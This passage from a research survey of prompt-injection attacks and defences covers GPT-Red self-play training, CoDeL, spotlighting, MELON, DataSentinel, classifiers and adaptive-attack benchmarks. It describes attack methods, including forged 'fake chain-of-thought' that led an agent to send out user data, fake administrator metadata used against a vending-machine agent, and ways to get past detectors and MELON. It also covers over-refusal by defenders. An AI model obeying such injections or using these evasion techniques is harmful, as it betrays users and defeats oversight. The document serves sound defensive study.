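2. It selects a place where the attacker's text will go, usually the output of a tool call, and a goal, such as making the defender post a secret key to a web address. The attacker typically sees the user's latest message and the original content at that place.
3. The attacker drafts an injection and tries it on the defender. It gets back the result, sometimes with a full record of the defender's actions and the probabilities of its tokens. It can revise the draft and try again before submitting a final version.
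4. Programs and language models check whether the final attack follows the rules. An invalid attack earns no reward.
5. The system discards the trial runs, inserts the final attack, and lets the defender continue from that point.
6. The attacker earns a reward if the defender does what the attacker wanted. The defender earns one for ignoring the injection and completing the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates the weights of both models.

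The rules in step 4 limit the attacker to realistic attacks. GPT-Red can change one tool response or a few unprivileged files, such as a downloaded market report. It can't change how the search tool works or edit the file where a user keeps standing instructions for a coding agent. Without these rules, the attacker could earn rewards for attacks that no outsider could carry out, and the defender would waste training on them.

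The rewards in step 6 are usually asymmetric, which discourages over-refusal. A defender that stops work as soon as it sees anything odd denies the attacker a reward but doesn't complete the user's task. IH-Challenge handled over-refusal with a separate group of harmless tasks.

OpenAI made most of the training tasks by converting ones it already used to teach its models ordinary skills. The tasks cover web research, email and calendars, coding, and calls to developers' own functions. In some, the attacker must submit an image, such as a banner on a web page or an altered receipt. As its models learn new kinds of work, OpenAI can add attacks to those tasks in the same way.

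OpenAI trained GPT-Red from the weights of GPT-5.5, using about as much computing power as it used for the reinforcement learning of its recent production models. OpenAI calls this the largest documented safety training run.

In smaller self-play experiments on IH-Challenge tasks, the attacker's success rate dipped whenever the defender learned to resist its current strategy, then recovered as the attacker found another. Simple attempts to override the system message appeared early, and more complex attacks emerged later. Wallace and colleagues compared these defenders with ones trained against attackers whose weights stayed fixed. The self-play defenders improved fastest and were the most robust on held-out tests, even compared with defenders whose fixed attacker could revise its drafts by querying them. This comparison is the paper's most direct evidence that an attacker should learn during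 training, though it concerns direct injections and a smaller model.

Later versions of the attacker were also generally better than earlier ones at breaking every version of the defender. If the attacker had only adapted to the latest defender, it would have lost some of its ability to break older ones.

### Why the attacker needs several opponents

When OpenAI first tried self-play with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. A successful attack earned the same reward whether it was new or repeated, so training did little to push the attacker toward new ones. A defender trained against such an attacker gets little practice with other kinds of attacks.

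Suppose instead that the attacker faces nine defenders, and its usual attack works on three of them. If it always uses that attack, it earns a reward a third of the time. It can earn more by probing each defender first and choosing an attack to suit, so training favours attackers that do this. OpenAI's pool included models that were highly robust to different types of attack, because one attack would still be enough if every defender had the same weakness.

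OpenAI tested this by training an attacker against nine defenders with fixed weights. It then took the attacks that had beaten one defender and tried them on the other eight. They did not always work, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them to particular defenders.

OpenAI had worked on this problem before. Its *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* explains that automated attackers tended either to repeat known strategies or to produce new attacks that failed. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an attempt to reward variety directly. It also notes that no single grader can judge every injection, because attackers have many different goals.

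Rewarding an attacker for variety requires a definition of what counts as a different attack. Training it against several defenders removes that requirement, because a new attack is valuable if it beats a defender that the old attacks could not.

### GPT-Red compared with people

OpenAI tested GPT-Red in an internal copy of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the 2025 public contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. OpenAI reports in its announcement that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human red-teamers in 13%.

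Part of this gap exists because GPT-Red could test its drafts on the target. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as people when it wrote attacks without querying the target, and much better when it could make queries. GPT-Red did better still, and only this further improvement can be credited to its training.

The 13% figure for humans also seems too low to represent everything the Arena's contestants found, because together they broke even Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). It probably reflects how often individual human attacks worked.

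Wallace and colleagues say the result does not make GPT-Red universally better than people, who may think of scenarios or classes of attack that it misses. Anthropic said in its account of Opus 4.5 that human researchers consistently outperformed automated systems at discovering creative attacks. Both companies could be right, since GPT-Red was given each scenario and goal, whereas a human red team may also have to work out where a system is exposed.

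GPT-Red also succeeded against a system in daily use, an AI agent that Andon Labs had built to run a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent took requests over Slack, set prices and ordered stock. GPT-Red received a description of the agent and practised on a simulation of it. It then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order an item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. The attack included false metadata that made the message seem to come from a trusted administrator. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were still being tested when it published the results.

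On another set of ten tasks, GPT-Red tried to steal data from a coding agent that used GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks. This suggests that GPT-Red's training helped most on the harder tasks.

GPT-Red's strongest attacks included forged reasoning, which OpenAI calls "fake chain-of-thought". In one simulated case, GPT-Red controlled a search result and filled it with realistic content and a passage that imitated the defender's reasoning. The passage cited an invented policy and concluded that the policy required a certain command. The defender later referred to this passage as if it were its own earlier reasoning and ran the command, which sent out the user's data. Ye and colleagues independently found the same kind of attack, and their experiments on how models misidentify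 the source of a text help explain why it works.

### What GPT-5.6 learned

OpenAI trained GPT-Red in self-play against models up to GPT-5.5, then used the finished attacker to generate injections for GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning. Earlier, weaker attackers had helped train previous models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper or GPT-5.3 according to the post.

The results vary a great deal with how closely each test resembled the training:

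| Test | How it differed from training | Share of attacks GPT-5.6 resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injections by GPT-Red | New environments | 99.95% |
| Direct injections with forged reasoning | New examples of a known type | 95.9% |
| GPT-Red in the copy of the Arena | New scenarios and goals | Over 96% |
| GPT-Red's strongest indirect injections, and tasks kept out of training | Harder attacks, new datasets, one entirely new domain | From just over 50% to 89% |
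| Human attacks from the Arena | Different attackers, but a fixed set | 100%, after correcting one grading error |

The forged-reasoning test shows the largest improvement, since GPT-5.1 had resisted only 5.2% of these attacks. The attacker had specialised in this technique, which made the test unusually hard for a model not trained against it. GPT-5.1 had been trained on the instruction hierarchy but not on attacks from a strong automated red-teamer. The two models also differ in other ways, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to GPT-Red.

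In the Arena, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1 and in under 4% of attempts against GPT-5.6. These figures can't be compared directly because one counts scenarios and the other counts attempts. OpenAI's per-attempt results for the models between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.6 do show steady improvement. The tests left out the protections that surround the model in OpenAI's products, so real attackers would probably succeed less often.

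The tests with results between 50% and 89% are the most informative about injection as a class. For one of them, OpenAI measured how often each of GPT-Red's attacks succeeded, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. For others, it left out one dataset from each area of work, such as web search or function calling. It also left all agentic coding out of this training. To do well, the model had to apply what it had learned to harder attacks and to kinds of work where it had not trained against GPT-Red.

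GPT-5.6 managed this to a substantial degree, which is much better evidence of general resistance than a test on a patched exploit. But at the lower end of the range, nearly half of the attacks in a test may still have succeeded. Wallace and colleagues warn that ambiguous cases and grading errors keep some models from reaching 100%, so the true figures may be somewhat better.

GPT-Red wrote the attacks in both halves, and a different attacker might use tactics that GPT-5.6 has never encountered. GPT-5.6 resisted all the human attacks from the Arena, which is some evidence that it can withstand other attackers. But people wrote those attacks for the models of 2025 and could not revise them for GPT-5.6. Google's test with 1,799 old injections showed that results from a fixed set of attacks can be misleading.

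The order of training also favoured the defender. GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, but GPT-Red had trained only against older models. GPT-Red could still query GPT-5.6 and revise each attack during the tests. When Guo and colleagues trained a new attacker against their finished IH-Challenge model, the attacker's success rate rose steadily. The GPT-Red paper includes no such test on GPT-5.6, though Wallace and colleagues expect more robust models to help train stronger attackers.

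OpenAI built the attacker, the defender and most of the tests. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red* (2026) describes GPT-Red as an internal system, and OpenAI keeps it separate from its deployed models so that criminals can't use it. This is a reasonable precaution, but it prevents independent researchers from repeating the experiments with the same attacker. They can still attack GPT-5.6 with their own methods.

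OpenAI says its tests found that the training left the model's ordinary capabilities unaffected and that the improvement did not come from refusing legitimate requests, but it gives no figures in its post or paper. The IH-Challenge results show why such figures matter.

GPT-Red has had less training with images, jailbreaks, and attacks that develop over several turns of a conversation. OpenAI plans to cover these areas more fully. Despite the good results on direct injections, Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved".

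### CoDeL and attacks that take effect later

Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) at Beihang University tested a similar idea on small open models in *CODEL*. They began by rewriting 48 attacks from AgentDojo, the simulated workplace, so that the malicious request was part of a plausible workflow and the agent would make several reasonable tool calls before the harmful one. They kept the attacker's goal, the place of the injection and the target tool the same. Successful attacks against Meta-SecAlign rose from 3 to 10, which showed that its training helped less when an attack didn't immediately change what the agent was doing.

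CoDeL trains a defender in rounds. At the start of each round, a search program looks for injections that still beat the current defender. It arranges them in a tree that branches by when the injection appears, then by method, then by wording. A language model, GLM-5.2, proposes new methods and wordings. At each level, the search first tries any branch it has not yet explored, then chooses the branch v with the highest value of

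(Nₛ / N_v) Λ + C √(ln N_u / N_v).

- N_v is the number of attacks tried in this branch, Nₛ is the number that succeeded, and N_u is the number tried in the branch above it.
- Λ is the average delay between the injection's appearance and the agent's first step towards the attacker's goal, for the attacks that succeeded. It is scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
- C controls how much the search explores.

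The first term favours attacks that succeed often and take effect late. The second favours branches with few attempts, so the search does not abandon them too early. The attacking model's weights stay fixed, unlike GPT-Red's. The search improves because it records which branches have worked.

The defender then trains on the attacks that beat it, along with some ordinary tasks. The agent gains 2 points for a step in which it recognises and refuses an injection, and loses 8 if it carries out the attack. It also gains 1.2 if the step advances the user's task, loses 0.15 if the step makes no progress, and loses 2.5 if it wastes the step. An agent that refuses the injection and continues with the task therefore gets 3.2, while one that refuses and wastes the step gets −0.5. The training algorithm rescales these scores before using them, but scoring progress separately still gives the agent a reason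 to finish the task.

Yang and colleagues also ran the training with one side fixed. When both sides could change, the attack success rate during training fell from 29.4% to 3.2% over ten rounds. When the defender faced only AgentDojo's original attacks, the rate fell faster, to 4.5% within three rounds and eventually to zero. But in the main AgentDojo test, 9.7% of attacks succeeded against the defender trained on fixed attacks, compared with 4.2% against the one trained on changing attacks. The defender had stopped learning from the fixed attacks while it was still vulnerable to others.

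When the defender was held fixed instead, the search raised its success rate from 27.3% to 66.2%, but it reached only 51.0% without the reward for delay. The search was therefore finding better attacks, and attacks that took effect late were an important part of the improvement.

The defender also resisted some attacks from other researchers without further training. On AutoDojo, a set of attacks that adapt to the defence under test, 8.1% succeeded against CoDeL and 18.9% against Meta-SecAlign. On ASPI, another adaptive set, the rates were 12.4% and about 17.5%. Both sets build on AgentDojo, which CoDeL had trained on, so these results show transfer to new attacks more than to new kinds of task. CoDeL also had the lowest attack success rate on LatentDojo, a set of 132 attack scenarios, but Yang and colleagues had collected those attacks with CoDeL's own search program.

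CoDeL was not the most secure method in every test. With Llama-3.1-8B on AgentDojo, 5.1% of attacks succeeded against CoDeL, compared with 2.5% against Meta-SecAlign. But under attack, the agent completed 79.7% of its users' tasks with CoDeL, compared with 61.0% with Meta-SecAlign. Yang and colleagues tested only models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether their search could find enough successful attacks to train a much stronger defender.

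## Filters and prompts placed around the model

Training a model to resist injections takes time, and only a company that controls the model can do it. Many developers build assistants on a model they rent. They can still change how the model receives untrusted text, and they can add a second model to check what comes in and what the assistant is about to do. Model vendors combine these defences with training.

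### Marking the untrusted text

Spotlighting, a set of techniques from Microsoft, changes the appearance of untrusted text so that the model can recognise it. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, describe three versions:

- Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the document.
- Datamarking replaces every space in the document with an unusual character, so the mark runs through the whole text.
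- Encoding converts the document to a format such as base64, which writes data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. A capable model can read this directly.

In each version, the system prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to obey anything in the marked text. This assumes that injections succeed because the model can't tell which tokens came from outside sources.

Hines and colleagues tested this on 1,000 documents, each containing a variation of a simple attack that ordered the model to reply with a single keyword. A warning in the system prompt made almost no difference to GPT-3.5 Turbo, while delimiters cut the attack success rate by about half. Datamarking cut it from about 50% to 3.1% when the model summarised documents. Encoding cut it to zero, but GPT-3.5 Turbo made decoding mistakes that left it much worse at ordinary language tasks. GPT-4 coped well with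 most encoded text. These models date from 2023, and nobody had adapted the attacks to the defence.

Hines and colleagues advise against delimiting because an attacker who learns the developer's delimiters can write them into the document. For datamarking, they suggest a new random marker for each request. If the marker has k characters from a set of N, the chance of guessing it is 1/N^k, or about one in 24 million for five characters from a set of 30. Some encodings, such as ROT13, are also unsafe. ROT13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places along, so applying it twice restores the original. An attacker can submit text already in ROT13, and the defence will turn it back into a readable instruction.

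A random marker stops an attacker from forging the boundary, but the model still reads the injection and may still obey it. Hines and colleagues compare spotlighting to old telephone networks that carried control tones on the same line as speech, at different frequencies. The separate frequencies prevented accidental interference, but people could still make free calls by imitating the tones.

They also admit that they don't clearly understand why spotlighting works. Shi and colleagues tested a version for Gemini that inserted a special token into emails every eight characters, and found that it worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the phrases that trigger an injection. If so, the defence depends partly on damaging the attacker's wording, and an attacker may be able to find wording that survives.

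### Repeating the user's request

Sandwiching puts the user's request both before and after the untrusted text. It assumes that the injection distracts the model from its task, and that a reminder will bring it back.

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested sandwiching with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the simulated workplace. It lowered the average success rate of four fixed attacks from 16.1% to 9.2%, and that of the strongest attack from 51% to 29%. The agent also completed more of its users' tasks under attack, 78% compared with 69%. Sandwiching is an easy improvement but a weak defense by itself.

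The reminder helps only if the injection competes with the user's task. Nasr and colleagues found injections that presented the harmful action as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request then gives the model no reason to refuse that step, and may give it another reason to carry it out. In their adaptive tests, sandwiching and spotlighting failed in nearly every case.

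Developers can also add worked examples of the model ignoring an injection to the prompt. Hines and colleagues found that this reduced the attack success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 5%, but they distrust the result because people choose both the examples and the test attacks from attacks they already know.

### Classifiers that look for injections

An injection classifier usually scans a document, email or web page before the assistant's model acts on it. Similar classifiers can check the assistant's proposed actions or final answer.

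Many classifiers, such as Meta's PromptGuard, are small models trained on a mixture of harmless text and known attacks. According to Nasr and colleagues, PromptGuard and two similar detectors use versions of BERT, a type of language model much smaller than the ones behind today's assistants. Google offers developers a proprietary detector called Model Armor. For Gemini in Gmail and Docs, Google trains a classifier on generated variants of the attacks in its catalogue. Developers can also ask a general-purpose model whether a text contains an injection, which needs no training but costs more per document.

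Zhu and colleagues compared the last approach, using GPT-4o, with a small trained classifier. With no attacks present, the classifier raised a false alarm on 62% of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, which would make the assistant almost useless. GPT-4o raised none, but it missed at least a fifth of the injections. Few of those it missed succeeded.

Anthropic uses a classifier to scan all untrusted content that enters Claude's context, including images and page elements designed to deceive. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* describes a second classifier that checks every action before Claude carries it out. The two classifiers use different evidence. With the hidden contract deadline, the first would check a marketing email containing an odd instruction, while the second would check an attempt to mark an unrelated message as read.

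### What happens after a detection

The simplest response to a detected injection is to stop the whole task. Zhu and colleagues used this rule for both classifiers in their comparison. With GPT-4o as the detector, the agent completed only 21% of its users' tasks under attack, compared with 69% with no defence. The rule also lets outsiders block legitimate tasks, for example by sending an email that sets off the classifier and stops the assistant from summarising the inbox.

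Other responses let the work continue. The software can block one action or pause it for the user's approval, and Anthropic does both in Claude in Chrome. The software can also steer the model, for example by adding a warning that the last page may contain an injection. In November 2025, Anthropic said its classifiers adjusted Claude's behaviour when they identified an attack, and that it had improved both the classifiers and this intervention.

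A milder response makes a false alarm less disruptive, but it also gives less protection against a real attack. A warned model can still obey the injection, and a user who sees many requests for approval may stop reading them.

### DataSentinel and its secret key

Some detectors test whether a text can take control of a model. In known-answer detection, the software tells a separate model to repeat a random string, the secret key, and to ignore the text that follows, which is the suspect document. If the model doesn't repeat the key, it has probably followed an instruction in the document, so the software flags the document.

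A model that resists injections well makes a poor detector, because it repeats the key as instructed even when the document contains an attack. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains the detector to be more vulnerable. The training alternates between two steps, as in the adversarial training of image classifiers. The first step searches for injections that take over the assistant's model but still let the detector repeat the key, and the second trains the detector on them.

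Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows everything, including the weights of both models, except the key. In their tests, DataSentinel missed at most 7% of injections from existing attacks and raised almost no false alarms. Ordinary known-answer detection missed up to 21% of optimised injections and wrongly flagged up to 10% of clean texts.

Keeping the key secret was not enough, because an attacker can succeed without guessing it by finding text that redirects the assistant but doesn't make the detector drop its own task. Nasr and colleagues did this with injections that redefined the user's task instead of openly replacing it. Liu and colleagues had already found DataSentinel less effective when the attacker wants a wrong answer to the user's own task. For example, a spammer may only want a spam filter to label a message harmless, which requires no new instruction.

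### MELON and its second run

MELON, from Zhu and colleagues, looks for actions that don't depend on what the user asked. Before the agent acts, MELON does the following:

1. It runs the model a second time on the same tool outputs, with a neutral request, such as one for a summary, in place of the user's.
2. It records any tool calls from this second run and keeps them for later steps, in case the agent attends to the user's task first and the injection afterwards.
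3. It converts each tool call into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares the agent's proposed call c with each recorded call h.
4. It stops the agent if the similarity, (c · h) / (|c| |h|), is above 0.8 for any pair.

In the email case, a request to summarise the text gives the model no reason to mark the deadline message as read. If the model proposes this anyway in the second run, something in the mail must have prompted it.

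Zhu and colleagues found that MELON reduced the success rate of fixed attacks on AgentDojo from 16.1% to 0.24% with GPT-4o. Under attack, the agent completed 59% of its users' tasks. Adding sandwiching raised this to 69%, about the same as with no defence. MELON roughly doubles the cost of model calls.

The defense raised false alarms in nine of the 97 tasks without attacks. In all nine, the user had asked the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as an online to-do list. Zhu and colleagues reasonably argue that these requests are dangerous, but a user who wrote the to-do list would still think the assistant was broken.

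MELON assumes that the attacker can change only outside content and doesn't know about the second run. An attacker who does know about it can tell the model to behave normally if its task is to summarise. Nasr and colleagues found that this usually worked. MELON also checks only tool calls. Of 66 attacks it missed in Zhu and colleagues' tests, 73% worked through the agent's written answer, for instance by persuading the user to buy something expensive.

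Zhu and colleagues also give a mathematical guarantee for a version with n different neutral requests. If the average similarity under attack is μ, the threshold is θ, and μ > θ, the chance of missing the attack is at most exp(−2n(μ − θ)²). For μ = 0.7, θ = 0.5 and n = 100, this is about 0.03%. But the bound holds only if the runs fail independently, and they are likely to fail together because they use the same model and read the same injection. The attacker can also try to push μ below θ, where the guarantee no longer applies.

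### Anthropic's browser test of November 2025

Anthropic measured how much protection its filters and prompts added for four models in its browser extension. An attack program called Best-of-N tried and combined known techniques, making 100 attempts in each simulated web environment.

The attack success rate is the share of encountered attacks that succeeded, so it is a rate per attack, not per environment. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 leaves out injections on pages a model never reached, because models take different routes through a website. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the outcomes. It sometimes counted a failed attack as a success but almost never did the reverse, so the true rates may be slightly lower.

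| Model | Model alone | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The old safeguards, which dated from the extension's launch as a research preview, did little for Opus 4.5. The difference between 8.0% and 7.6% could be due to chance, since each figure comes from roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts. The improved safeguards, which included a better classifier and a new system prompt, stopped at least 80% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against each model. Anthropic still considered an attack success rate of about 1% a meaningful risk. A classifier trained on past attacks should do best against known techniques like the ones in this test, so the safeguards might stop a smaller share of new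 kinds of attack.

### Whether later models gain as much

For newer models, the benefit depends heavily on the kind of work. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, gives results with and without current safeguards. In coding and computer use, where the model operates a screen, the safeguards were classifiers on incoming content, which Anthropic calls probes. In the browser, Anthropic tested "auto mode", which adds the classifier that checks actions. The table shows results with step-by-step reasoning switched on:

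| Setting and model | Successful attempts, without and with safeguards | Scenarios broken at least once, without and with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, Opus 4.8 | 7.03%, 2.09% | 23, 15 of 40 |
| Coding, Opus 5 | 0.56%, 0.18% | 13, 4 of 40 |
| Computer use, Opus 4.8 | 7.14%, 5.11% | 7, 8 of 14 |
| Computer use, Opus 5 | 0.54%, 0.25% | 1, 1 of 14 |
| Browser, Opus 4.8 | 31.5%, 0.08% | 81, 1 of 129 |
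| Browser, Opus 5 | 3.70%, 0% | 11, 0 of 129 |

In the browser, safeguards reduce failures even more than they did in 2025. Opus 4.8 failed almost a third of the time without them and once in 1,290 attempts with them. The safeguards had also improved quickly. In May, VentureBeat reported a failure rate of 0.5% with safeguards, citing the model's system card.

The probes help much less in computer use. They stopped under a third of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded against Opus 4.8, and did not reduce the number of scenarios that attackers could break. Safeguards also left earlier models vulnerable. VentureBeat reported that with 200 attempts, attackers broke Claude Opus 4.6 in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The probes also did little for Claude Mythos 5 in coding, where they lowered the attack success rate only from 0.45% to 0.41%.

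The action classifier may explain why the browser results are so much better, but the tasks and attackers also differed between settings. The attacker had 200 attempts per scenario in coding and computer use and only 10 in the browser. Anthropic says the two layers of auto mode fail independently because one checks incoming data and the other checks outgoing actions. Checking different evidence should help, but a convincing story could make both the email and the resulting action look legitimate. Anthropic published no false-alarm rates with these results, so they don't show how often the safeguards interrupt legitimate work.

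### Rare attacks and false alarms

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one document in 100,000 contains an injection, and that a classifier detects 99% of injections and wrongly flags 0.5% of clean documents. Out of 10 million documents:

- 100 contain an injection, and the classifier catches 99 of them.
- 9,999,900 are clean, and the classifier flags about 50,000 of them.

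If a filter raises about 500 false alarms for each injection it catches, a flagged document has only a 0.2% chance of containing an injection. A user whose assistant reads 200 documents a day might see one false alarm a day and receive a real injection about once every 500 days. Long before then, the user would probably have learned to click past the warning.

The numbers are invented, but the first is about the rate at which the web scan cited by Damianakis and Psounis found injections. The rate would be much higher for someone attackers were targeting.

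To reduce false alarms to one per attack caught, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one clean document in 100,000. Small tests can't show that a classifier's false-alarm rate is this low. GPT-4o raised no false alarms in Zhu and colleagues' 97 tasks, but its true rate could still be up to about 3%.

Developers can reduce false alarms by using the classifier to decide which documents need a slower, more expensive check. In the example, only about 50,000 of the 10 million documents would need it. If the second check wrongly flagged 1% of the clean ones, and its errors were independent of the first classifier's, about 500 false alarms would remain, or roughly five for each real catch. Developers can also ignore flags unless the assistant is about to do something harmful, since a false alarm about a newsletter hardly matters if the assistant is only summarising it.

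Filters are most useful against attackers who reuse known techniques or don't know which defences they face. A small classifier takes little compute to run, and the developer can update it after a new attack without retraining the assistant's model. Nasr and colleagues got past every detector they tested, but they still recommend using detectors as one layer of a defence because these stop unsophisticated and opportunistic attacks.

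## How robustness is tested and what the numbers show

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences, four of which were detectors. Ten of the twelve are meant to stop prompt injection, and the other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks. Most of the papers that introduced these defences reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues' attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. They blame the low original figures on weak tests, in which developers reused lists of attacks that had worked against older models or ran a general-purpose search program without adapting it to the defence.

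### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The researchers tested eight of the defences on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, the simulated workplace. They compared AgentDojo's standard attack, a single fixed template, with their own search program, which could try up to 800 candidate attacks per scenario. A scenario counted as broken if any candidate worked. The table shows the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the assistant's model, except for Meta-SecAlign, which is itself a model.

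| Type of defence | Defence | Scenarios broken by fixed attack | Scenarios broken by adaptive search | User tasks done with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Prompt | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt | Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Training | Meta-SecAlign | 5% | 96% | 73% |
| Classifier | Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| Classifier | PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
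| Classifier | Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Classifier | PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| Second run | MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |

Meta-SecAlign's own paper had reported that fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time. PIGuard held up best against the search, but the assistant completed only about half as many of its users' tasks with PIGuard running. Some of PIGuard's protection therefore comes from removing text that the assistant needs. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the protection would hold if developers tuned PIGuard to an acceptable number of false alarms.

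For the other four defences, the researchers mainly used attackers trained by reinforcement learning. Their attacker beat StruQ in every case, usually by imitating system messages. It also beat DataSentinel every time, and the hijacked model did the attacker's task about as accurately as a model with no defence. The jailbreak defences RPO and Circuit Breakers failed in 98% and 100% of cases, respectively. Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking all twelve defences by these rates, because the tasks and attacks differed.

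A low score against fixed attacks can also be due to the model rather than the defence. The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so any defence tested on that model would have appeared perfect. On the same model, the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no defence, 47% with spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues expect several runs per scenario to raise these rates.

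The human contestants succeeded on all 29 combinations that they shared with the search program, but MELON still made successful attacks much harder to find. In one scenario, the organisers ran the same challenge with and without it. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in thinking mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. Across all models, contestants found 69 successful attacks against MELON. Spotlighting did not clearly make attacks harder. In its scenario, the success rate rose on four of the six models, probably because contestants' skill and effort varied between challenges.

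### The attackers' advantages

Nasr and colleagues gave their attack programs help that a criminal would rarely have. When the search program attacked a detector, it received the detector's confidence score and whether the text had been flagged. The trained attackers received the section of each paper that explained how the defence worked. No one was watching for suspicious activity, so the 800 attempts carried no risk of being caught.

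The researchers chose these conditions to find out whether a defence could be broken at all, not how many resources it would take. They argue that a defence isn't secure if someone can defeat it by running a cluster of ordinary AI chips for a day.

Their results also suggest that many of the breaks did not depend on a large query budget. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took between 14 and 46 queries, depending on the defence. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios when the researchers gave it no description of the defence, and in 95% when they did. The budget mattered more on GPT-5 Mini with MELON, where the median successful search took 110 queries. These medians exclude scenarios that the search never broke.

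Nasr and colleagues left out systems that fix the assistant's plan before it reads any untrusted text. In most of the study's scenarios, no injection could have changed that plan. The results therefore apply to defences based on prompts, training and detectors, and do not show that every possible defence fails.

### AutoDojo and a cheaper attacker

*AutoDojo* tests what an attacker with far fewer resources can do. It adds an automated attacker to AgentDojo and to AgentDyn, a newer set of simulated tasks. In each of six rounds, a language model receives a ranked list of earlier injections with their success rates, proposes an explanation for the results, and writes a new injection. It has no information about which defence is in place. Its only feedback is the number of successes, which a real attacker could also get, for example by counting the payments that arrive.

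Each injection also has to work for several user requests, because an attacker who plants a malicious invoice doesn't know what the user will ask. AutoDojo's attack success rate is the share of pairs of user request and attacker goal for which the final injection works. This is harder for the attacker than Nasr and colleagues' search, where one success in 800 tries was enough to break a scenario, so the two sets of rates are not comparable.

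The results on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant's model included these:

| Defence | Fixed attack | AutoDojo | User tasks done with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Spotlighting | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
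| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

The last four defences limit the assistant's actions, and they resisted attacks much better than the filters did. CaMeL and ROPE, which control where the values in a tool call may come from, were the strongest overall. CaMeL stopped every attack on this model, but the assistant could complete only about a quarter of its users' tasks. ROPE let a few attacks through but reduced the assistant's usefulness much less. Four of AutoDojo's six authors also developed ROPE, so a test by other researchers would be valuable.

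PIGuard removed nearly all of the original attack, which contained an open command to send money. AutoDojo's version was a planted bill that looked ordinary and included a notice that the payment details had changed. PIGuard let it through because no sentence in it read as a command to an assistant. The user had asked the assistant to pay the bill, so it paid the attacker.

Prompt injection attacks work best when the user lets the content the assistant reads determine what it does. Against the PIGuard defence, AutoDojo attacks succeeded in 17% of cases where the user had specified the whole action, and in 54% where the user had asked the assistant to do whatever a document required. The second figure comes from only 24 cases, but it fits a pattern also seen when no defence is used.

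GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and newer models resist these attacks better. With no defence, AutoDojo succeeded in 8.7% of cases on GPT-5.4-mini and 1.8% on Claude Haiku 4.5. Adding PIGuard to DeepSeek V4 Pro, a stronger model, stopped every fixed attack, but AutoDojo still succeeded in 8.2% of cases. The share of user tasks completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%.

AutoDojo probably understates what a determined attacker could do. Doubling its rounds to twelve raised its success rate against PIGuard from 28.0% to 30.8%. It also has to write a new injection even if an old one works better, which is why some of its rates are below those of the fixed attack. However, its success rate fell to 23.4% when it could see PIGuard's scores, because it focused on getting past the filter and wrote injections that the assistant no longer followed.

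### Google DeepMind's swarm of attackers

By 2026, some older tests had become too easy to separate the best models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent Gemini models and some Claude models fail less than 1% of the time against attacks replayed from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, built a harder test to find out whether the problem was close to solved.

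One test uses 100 generated scenarios in which the attacker wants a tool call that is unrelated to the user's request and need not be harmful. In one scenario, the user asks the assistant to book a tutoring session. The booking tool's reply contains an injection that tries to make the assistant record a particular blood pressure and heart rate in a health app. The attack succeeds only if the model's next step calls the right tool with almost exactly the right values.

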